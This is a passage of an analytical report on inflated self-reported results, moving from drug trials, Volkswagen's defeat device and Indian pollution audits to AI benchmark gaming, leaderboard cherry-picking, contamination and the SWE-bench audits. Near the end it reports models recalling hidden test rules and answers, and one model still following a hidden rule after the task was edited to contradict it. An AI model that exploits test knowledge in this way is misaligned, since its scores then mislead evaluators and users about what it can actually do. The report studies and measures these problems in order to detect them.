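*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, gives a broader but less direct comparison. It pooled papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. They scored about as well on standard quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which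 treatment). A reader who used those checks to filter out bias would therefore have missed most of it. Because the two groups consist of different studies, some of the gap may not come from bias. For example, companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs that are likely to succeed.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Carmakers test new models for exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In the spring of 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary American roads. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the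 limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit.

Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and offered a recall. Californian regulators tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015 the company admitted to using a "defeat device". The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure to detect when a car was undergoing the official test, and only then switched on the full emission controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency said emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

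This was fraud, but even an honest, independent tester would not have exposed it by repeating the official test, because the laboratory readings were accurate for a car in test mode. The engineers exposed the software by testing cars under conditions it had not been written to detect. They had not set out to catch Volkswagen. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, had hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits.

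### New rules for auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth could lose the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested new rules in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new rules and left the others under the old ones.

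The new rules changed three things:

- **Choice.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit. In the second year they could also earn a bonus for accurate readings.
- **Checking.** Independent technicians revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurement. An auditor could not know which readings they would check.

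The researchers also measured pollution themselves in both groups. Auditors under the old system had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the researchers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, much as the ambulance times had clustered at eight minutes.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from a truthful report, because the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme violations.

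Because the researchers chose at random which factories came under the new rules, the rules almost certainly caused the improvement. It is much less clear which of the three rules contributed to it, since they were all applied together. Assigning auditors at random might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough by themselves.

### Trial results before and after registration

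In medicine, the main reform was to make researchers declare their plans publicly. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered the main outcome in advance for all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones.

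A likely reason is that researchers in the earlier period could measure many outcomes and then present the best one as the main result. About half of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If their researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards, the later success rate might have been similar to the earlier one.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, though. Standard treatment for heart disease improved greatly over these decades, which left less room for a new drug to show a benefit, and researchers may already have tested the most promising ideas. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor the use of placebos explained the change. Still, registration probably explains only part of such a large drop, and the later figure depends on just two successful trials.

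Antidepressant trials provide a second before-and-after comparison, and this time the FDA's files show the actual results in both periods. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the earlier paper by examining 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half of the trials positive. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

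Some distortion persisted. One article combined two negative trials of the same drug and departed from the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. The combined result was positive, but Turner and colleagues calculated that it would not have been significant under the original plan. They think the registration rules played a major role in the overall improvement, but they also point to lawsuits and bad publicity, which might have changed behaviour without new rules. Enforcement of the law has been weak, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

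### What carries over to AI evaluation

The percentages in these studies are not estimates of how far AI developers' figures are off. The distortion varied widely even between antidepressants, and an AI developer has different incentives from a drug company, a schoolteacher or a factory.

The conditions that made self-supplied data more reliable are more likely to carry over. Drug companies gave the FDA a much fuller account than journal readers got, and the same auditors in Gujarat reported differently under different rules. So a reader of a system card should ask whether the developer committed itself to the test in advance, whether anyone else can see all the results, and whether someone might repeat the measurement. These questions are easier to answer than whether the developer is honest. (Who should pay an AI evaluator is a harder question than it was in Gujarat, and a later section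 takes it up.)

Detailed data also helped investigators in almost every case. They found the false ambulance times and altered answer sheets in individual records, although the averages had looked fine. Outsiders cannot do that kind of check with a system card that gives only one percentage for each test.

Some of the methods are too slow for AI. Turner and colleagues published their first comparison about 20 years after the FDA approved the oldest drug in it, but the drug was still the same molecule. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Chicago's retest, done within weeks, is a better example to follow. Retesting may even be easier with AI, because an evaluator with access to a model can rerun a test without recruiting pupils or patients.

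AI evaluators also have no settled physical quantity to measure, whereas a technician in Gujarat could take a reading from the same chimney as the auditor, in the same units. Two competent evaluators can get very different scores from one AI model, as with Astra's 99.9% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and neither has to be lying. A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is evidence of distortion only if both used the same model version, harness, computing budget and scoring rule. Chicago's schools had no physical quantity to measure either, but their retest worked because the same pupils took an equivalent test under known conditions.

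The small number of developers is a harder problem. Duflo and colleagues compared two groups of more than 200 factories each, and Jacob and Levitt had about 1,000 classes per grade every year. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If a new rule applied to three of them and their figures changed, nobody could be confident that the rule was the cause. Random selection could still work within a company, because each one reports many results. After publication, an outside body could pick some of those results at random and repeat the tests. This would estimate how often the developer's figures can be reproduced, though it could not show which rules make them more reliable.

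## Picking the best result from many tests

The heart researchers could measure many outcomes and present the best one as the main result without falsifying anything. An AI developer can do much the same by testing many versions of a model, or one version under many set-ups, and publishing only the highest score. That score is accurate, but it probably overstates the model's ability, because choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as skill.

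### Twenty points from luck alone

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model in a public ranking. The model's true score is 1,200, and each copy's measured score has a standard error of 10 points, so it typically differs from the true score by about that much. A copy picked at random is equally likely to score above or below 1,200, but the best of the 27 is almost certain to score above it.

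If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average size of the overstatement is:

expected overstatement = σ × *e*(*N*)

Here σ is the standard error and *e*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. *e*(*N*) is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for a hundred. The best of the 27 copies therefore scores about 20 points too high. Most of the overstatement comes from the first few tests. The best of ten copies already scores 15 points too high, and going from 27 copies to a hundred adds only another five.

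The copies' errors are often correlated. If all the copies take the same exam and the questions happen to suit the model, every copy benefits. This shared luck doesn't affect which copy scores highest, so only the rest of the error adds to the overstatement from picking the best. If the copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes σ × *e*(*N*) × √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.46, the overstatement falls from 20 points to about 15, and at 0.92 it falls to less than 6.

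Even a modest overstatement can reverse a ranking. A rival might enter a better model, with a true score of 1,215, only once and with the same standard error. The best of the 27 independent copies would still outscore it about two times in three.

In practice, developers test versions that differ in ability, so picking the highest score selects for ability as well as luck. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10. The best measured score will then be about 45 points above the average version. By the formula for regressional error given earlier, four fifths of this lead, or 36 points, is a real difference in whatever the test measures, and 9 points are luck. Choosing the best version is an ordinary part of developing a model, and the developer misleads people only about the 9 points. The competition may still be unfair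 if rivals could not test as many versions.

### Private testing before Llama 4

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers launched in 2023. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site's operators, LMArena, turn the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley–Terry method, which assumes that model A beats model B with probability:

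1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of the votes, a difference few users would notice. The standard error of a score is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, so reducing it to 10 points takes about 1,200 votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sources covering 2 million of these contests, 243 models, and 42 developers and other providers. The public records left out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 contests themselves between January and March 2025, and in each one asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They counted another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from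 academic laboratories.

A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Several entries that called themselves ChatGPT were LMArena's own experimental software, and Singh and colleagues classified them as LMArena's. But LMArena did not include the count of 27 in its published list of the paper's claims that it considered wrong.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different checkpoints (saved versions from training) of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

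Several of the researchers had a stake in the result because they worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of a complaint. They had noticed in 2024 that the site was showing one of Cohere's models to voters less often than competitors' models. A competitor has a reason to look for unfairness and to describe it in strong terms. This potential bias matters more for the paper's estimate of how much private testing helps than for the count of private versions and the paired scores.

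The weakest part of *The Leaderboard Illusion* is its estimate of how much a developer gains by testing many versions of a model and picking the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated this by drawing the scores of imaginary versions from a bell curve and recording the highest. The May 2025 version of the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in the main text, but about 50 points for 20 versions in an appendix. Both can't be right for the same simulation, since more versions should produce a larger gain. The first figure would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. The abstract of the final paper, published at NeurIPS, gives no figure for the simulated gain, but it adds that the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

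### The customised Maverick

Meta's leaderboard entry was also an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one Meta released for the public to download. In a statement on X in April 2025, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the listed model to suit human preferences. LMArena also said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what LMArena expected from developers, and that it would update its rules.

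This can mislead people even if no luck is involved. Millions of further votes would have given a more precise score for the experimental model, but they would have told users little about the model they could download. (How a developer could prove that two models match is a question for a later section.)

### What the operators replied

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the size of the advantage and the charge of favouritism. It points out that Singh and colleagues left out the error ranges for the identical copies' scores. With those ranges, the scores were 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 +18/−22 (or +22/−18). The ranges overlap, so the scores are no evidence that the two copies differ.

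LMArena is right, but its answer does not remove the problem. If the ranges are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 14 points on average by chance, so the observed gap of 15 to 17 points is unsurprising. A developer that can keep the higher score and discard the other would gain about 7 points on average, and wider error ranges would increase that gain.

LMArena's second objection is that the simulated gain of 100 points has nothing to do with Chatbot Arena, because Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The two sides' estimates for identical models are fairly close. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation, σ√(2 ln *N*), that is too high for numbers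 of this size. The formula with *e*(*N*) gives about 14 points.

They disagree mainly about versions that differ in ability. Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain from selecting the best version as bias. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best model by testing with real users. The earlier example supports LMArena on this point, since 36 of the 45 points were real. But "better" in that calculation means only that voters on this site prefer the model. If some versions please voters in ways that don't help other users, such as by writing in a more flattering style, testing many versions is an efficient way to find them. Neither side measured how often this happens.

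LMArena says that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also denies that private testing was an unstated policy, since it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that all developers can test several versions, which suggests that the existing rules were unclear on this. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only when they asked about their own model.

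LMArena also objected that the paper put open models' share of the leaderboard at only 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The May 2025 version of the paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, which people can download but under more restrictive licences, for a total of 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in about 34% of contests. More appearances also give a developer more user requests to train on.

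### The rules now

The site is now called Arena. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private versions and withdraw them. Arena shares the results privately with the developer. But once testing of a public model starts, the developer can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. New votes correct for luck because the developer did not use them to choose the model. In the earlier example of 27 identical copies with 1,200 votes each, the best score was 20 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes for the winner and pools them with the old ones, the overstatement falls to 7.5 points (20 × 1,200/3,200). If it discards the old votes, the expected overstatement is zero. In its 2025 reply,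 LMArena said it planned to require 2,000 new votes for models from developers that had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The current rule applies to any model tested before release, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are enough or whether the old ones still count.

Arena has also tightened its rules about which version of a model it lists. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the models turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public one. These rules address the Maverick problem, though they depend on someone noticing any difference between the two models.

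Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every version submitted, including private ones, and setting a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. With three identical copies and a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high instead of 20. Arena has adopted neither proposal, but it has adopted a third, a public list of the models it has retired.

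Publishing every score would help readers most, because they could see how many versions a developer had tried and how much the scores varied. But developers use private tests to find out whether an unfinished model is any good, and some would test less if every failure became public. Publishing only the number of versions tested would give readers much of the benefit and reveal less about unreleased products.

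### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Readers usually don't know how many versions a developer tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) propose judging a published lead by calculating the largest number of hidden versions the developer could have tested for the lead to still be good evidence.

Their method starts with *z*, the lead over a particular rival divided by the standard error of that lead. With only one version, a lead counts as statistically supported at the usual 5% level if *z* is above 1.645. Now suppose that the developer tested *k* versions and that none of them is truly better than the rival. In the worst case, where all of them are exactly as good as the rival, the chance that the best one shows a lead of at least *z* is:

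1 − E[Φ((*z* − √*r* × *G*) / √(1 − *r*))^*k*]

*G* is the luck that all the developer's versions share, and *r* is the correlation between their leads over the rival. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. The expression in square brackets is the probability that all *k* versions stay below *z* for a given *G*. E averages this over the possible values of *G*, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one version reaches *z*.

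Yang and Chen repeat the calculation for different correlations. For each one, they find the largest number of hidden versions, *k*, that keeps the chance at or below 5%, which gives a sensitivity curve. The table shows the lead a developer would need if it had tested 27 versions and each version's score had a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's.

| Assumed correlation between versions | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
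|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| No assumption | 2.90 | 27 |

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models by their average score on fixed benchmarks. On the older leaderboard, the first-place model led its comparator by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would be convincing if the developer had tested only one version. At a correlation of 0.56, it holds up with as many as 17 hidden versions, but not with 27. For it to hold up with 27, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 once they allow for uncertainty in the other inputs. On the newer leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors held up with 27 versions under every adjustment they applied at a correlation of 0.56. They took the number 27 from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena as a reference point, and have no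 evidence of how many versions these other developers tested.

The method assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that every pair of hidden versions has at least the stated correlation, and that the developer settled on its versions before seeing any results from the benchmark. Private testing on Arena makes the last assumption doubtful, because the developer receives the results and can use them to build the next version, which the method doesn't account for.

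The correlation between versions is hard to estimate even with full access to the models. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school maths problems. Across all the individual questions, the versions' results had a typical correlation of 0.90. But a leaderboard that gives both benchmarks equal weight is affected more by chance on the shorter one, GSM8K, which accounted for 91% of the random variation in the average score. The versions agreed much less on the maths problems, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. When Yang and Chen allowed the choice of MMLU subjects to vary as well as the questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. Both figures are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about which parts of the test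 could have been different. The choice between them changes how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before chance alone might explain its lead.

On Chatbot Arena, the errors of models from the same developer appear to be almost uncorrelated, based on Yang and Chen's analysis of 135,632 public contests between 52 models. One reason is that different versions mostly face different visitors and requests, so chance affects their scores mostly independently. The overstatement of 20 points in the first example is therefore a better guide to Arena than the 15 points for correlated errors.

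They examined 394 claims that a model on the older Open LLM Leaderboard was better than another developer's model ranked next to it. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically supported, even assuming no developer had privately tested other versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, so choosing the higher-ranked model was little better than a coin toss for finding the better one.

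Models far apart in the leaderboard's ranking can still differ clearly, but with 395 models crowded together, most neighbours were bound to have similar scores. Developers advertise being first, and that claim depends on a small gap that the data usually can't support. Chatbot Arena has the same problem. Apart from two larger gaps, the leads between neighbours at the top ranged from 0.04 to 1.4 standard errors. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten with a lead of 1.0 standard errors, so its exact rank would have been uncertain even if Meta had tested no other version.

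### Choosing the harness and the budget

A developer with only one version of a model can still choose from many results by varying the harness, prompt, number of retries and computing budget. Four harnesses, three prompts and three budgets make 36 set-ups. On a benchmark of 200 problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If all 36 set-ups were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 7.5 points too high. The real figure would be lower because every set-up tests the same model on the same problems.

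Some set-ups really are better, however, and the difference can be far too large to be luck. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its earlier reasoning, and rerunning the test would not remove this gap. The higher score fairly describes what Astra can do with that feature, and a customer who can use the feature may care about that score most. But it is misleading for a developer to compare its own model's score on a specially designed harness with a rival's score on the standard one. A rival that scored 70% on the standard harness would look 30 points worse than Astra, although it scored 7 points higher under the same conditions.

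An older dispute shows how hard it is to explain such a gap afterwards. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and the two had also used different sets of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. It is impossible to tell from the 15-point gap how much each difference contributed, and the gap is not evidence that OpenAI reported a false score. But the December score was a poor guide to the performance of the model people could use in April.

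A similar disagreement arose over o1, an earlier OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Reiter (2025) reports that an outsider, Alejandro Cuadron, ran the test himself and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter concludes that OpenAI gamed the benchmark by adjusting the test in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless. The lower score alone doesn't prove this, because Cuadron's harness may have suited the model badly. Separating the two explanations would require running several models with both harnesses to see whether OpenAI's harness helped its own model more than the others.

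Retries can raise a score without any change to the model. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in one attempt. If it gets five independent attempts and the tester counts a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the score rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Another model that also averages 30% might gain nothing from retries, because it always solves the same 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. Readers therefore can't convert a five-attempt score into a single-attempt score. A score with several attempts is useful if the user can easily check which answer is right, as a programmer can by running tests. The single-attempt score is more relevant to a patient who asks a medical question and can't easily tell which of five different answers is right.

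A developer could also choose a computing budget at which its own model does especially well, since scores can keep rising with the token limit, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. A fairer report would give the scores at several budgets, with the cost of each, so that readers could compare two models at a price they would pay.

Developers need to search for good set-ups, but they can avoid most of the overstatement from luck by choosing the set-up on some problems and reporting its score on the rest. A developer with 400 problems could use 200 for each step. The reported score would have a standard error about 1.4 times as large as it would with all 400, but the search would no longer inflate the score.

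## Training on the test and tuning to the benchmark

Setting problems aside for the final score works only if they were not in the model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where most benchmarks are also available. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data includes test questions or answers. Even without contamination, a developer can raise a score by training on similar material or by keeping whichever training methods produce the highest benchmark scores.

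### Leaks, look-alikes and choices of method

Test items often leak into training data by accident, because people copy benchmark questions into web pages and code repositories that developers then collect. Developers filter out known test items, but the filters can fail. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error. Deliberately training on test items breaks a basic rule of machine learning, and a developer that presented the resulting score as a measure of ability would be deceiving its readers.

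Training a model on material that resembles a test is usually deliberate, and no general rule forbids it. GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, comes with its own training problems. But look-alikes also get in by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training items that would teach a model to solve a particular test problem, even if the wording was different. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming contest site. A developer could hardly avoid some of these, since one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list and any large collection of Python code will contain examples of that. Standard filters mostly look for matching strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the look-alikes.

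Choosing training methods by their benchmark scores is even harder to avoid, because a developer needs some way to compare methods. Although no test question enters the training data, over hundreds of such decisions the developer keeps methods that raise the benchmark score, including some that don't improve the model's other work. This doesn't break any rule unless the developer claims that the benchmark wasn't used in the model's development.

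### Writing a fresh test

A model that has learned school maths should do as well on new problems as on old ones of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from AI. Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

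This method can raise a false alarm, mainly if the new problems are harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one, and people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets. Small drops can still be due to chance. If a model solves 80% of each set, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of two or three points is weak evidence.

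Almost every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some mathematics as well as some of the test.

Researchers have since applied the idea to programming with MaxxBench, a benchmark that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Changing a task can also make it harder, so added difficulty may explain some of the drop. A difference in difficulty may also explain some of the gap in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, which reports that GPT-5 completed 23.1%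 of tasks from public code but only 14.9% from companies' private code.

A fresh test can also fail to detect tuning to a benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had never seen. A new test in the style of MuSR would therefore have shown no drop in accuracy. The model did not improve on a different benchmark of detective puzzles, but it scored so close to chance there that a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown.

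The gain on unseen MuSR problems was still 10 to 11 points when only 4 in every 10,000 training items were reworded test problems, which was the researchers' estimate of the natural rate. But they found no MuSR look-alikes in the parts of Olmo 3's real training data that they searched. The experiment shows that such material could raise a score, but not whether it raised Olmo 3's.

### Recall of the test text

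A more direct check is whether a model can reproduce test text that is not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports this check on four base models, which have had only the first stage of training, where a model learns to continue text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next problems in the test set, in order and with their official answers. It also repeated the misspelling "examble" from one of them, which it could not have worked out for itself.

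The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question and the answer both matched in full. By that rule, 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of GSM8K counted as leaked for ERNIE. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and 0.8%. Even a full match can be a false alarm. On WinoGrande, a benchmark made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, all four models had match rates of 13% to 14%. The researchers note that the pairing can produce such matches, since a model given one sentence can often infer the other.

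A model that can recall test items must have been exposed to them, but its score is not necessarily too high. The researchers recalculated the scores with every matching item marked wrong, apparently including those on WinoGrande. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. These losses are upper limits on the effect of the detected leaks, because marking an item wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it without the leak.

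The true effect could be much smaller. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2% after the adjustment, which counted only correct answers to items with no detected leak. Those items made up just 19.9% of the test, so the model got about 86% of them right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If 86% was its real ability, the leak added about 5 points rather than 74. Its real ability may have been lower, since the strict rule would miss items that the model had memorised less exactly. In a small audit of six older models, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) estimated that contamination added 3 to 5 points on MMLU, depending on the subject.

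Recall is harder to interpret when a model could have guessed the missing text. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, asks for a Bach-style harmony, and its hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges, which the task does not mention. A harmony textbook would give similar ranges, so the model could have guessed them. But Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on only one. In an earlier study, Kimi K3.1 also kept following a hidden rule after researchers edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as guesswork.

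New test items can show how often guessing succeeds. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could fill in missing parts of test items. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on older benchmarks. They still got some of the new ones right, probably because answer options follow predictable patterns, so success on an older benchmark is evidence of memorization only if it exceeds the success rate on new problems.

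### Before and after the training cutoff

Every model has a training cutoff, the date at which its developer stopped collecting training data. A model can't have memorised questions written after that date, so a sharp fall in its score on newer questions suggests that it had seen the older ones. But the score may also fall because the newer questions are harder or require knowledge of events or software from after the cutoff. A stated cutoff can be misleading too, if the developer used later material in the final stages of training.

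A second model with a later training cutoff helps separate the effect of exposure to the questions from the effect of their difficulty. Suppose one model's cutoff is in January and another's is in September, and a benchmark contains some questions from last year and some from this spring. The January model scores 70% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones. The September model, whose training data could include both sets, scores 75% and 70%. Its 5-point drop suggests how much harder the new questions are, so exposure would explain the other 10 points of the January model's 15-point drop. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally and that the September model was exposed to both sets to the same extent.

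*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a simpler version, which compares models with different training cutoffs on the same questions about company reports. Using the same questions rules out differences in difficulty, but models with later cutoffs are usually better anyway, so a higher score doesn't show that the test was in their training data.

### The SWE-bench audits

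SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that involve fixing bugs in open-source Python software. A model gets the code and a description of the bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created this version in 2024. It stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because it had found faulty tests and contamination.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench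 Verified* gives an earlier error-rate estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

A model that solves an almost impossible problem may be reproducing an answer from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added this setting.

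OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for hints and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The models may have learned the repairs from the public software rather than from the benchmark. That knowledge would help a programmer working on the same software, but not one working on private code. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the problems each model could recall, so the audit doesn't show how much contamination raised the scores.

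OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probe had found fewer and milder cases of recall there, but it later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. By then, the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solving every sound task would earn only about 70 points, so at least 10 of the 80 points came from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. OpenAI estimates that 4% or 9% of tasks have this fault, depending on who did the review. That could account for much of the 10 points, and the rest would require lucky guesses or memory.

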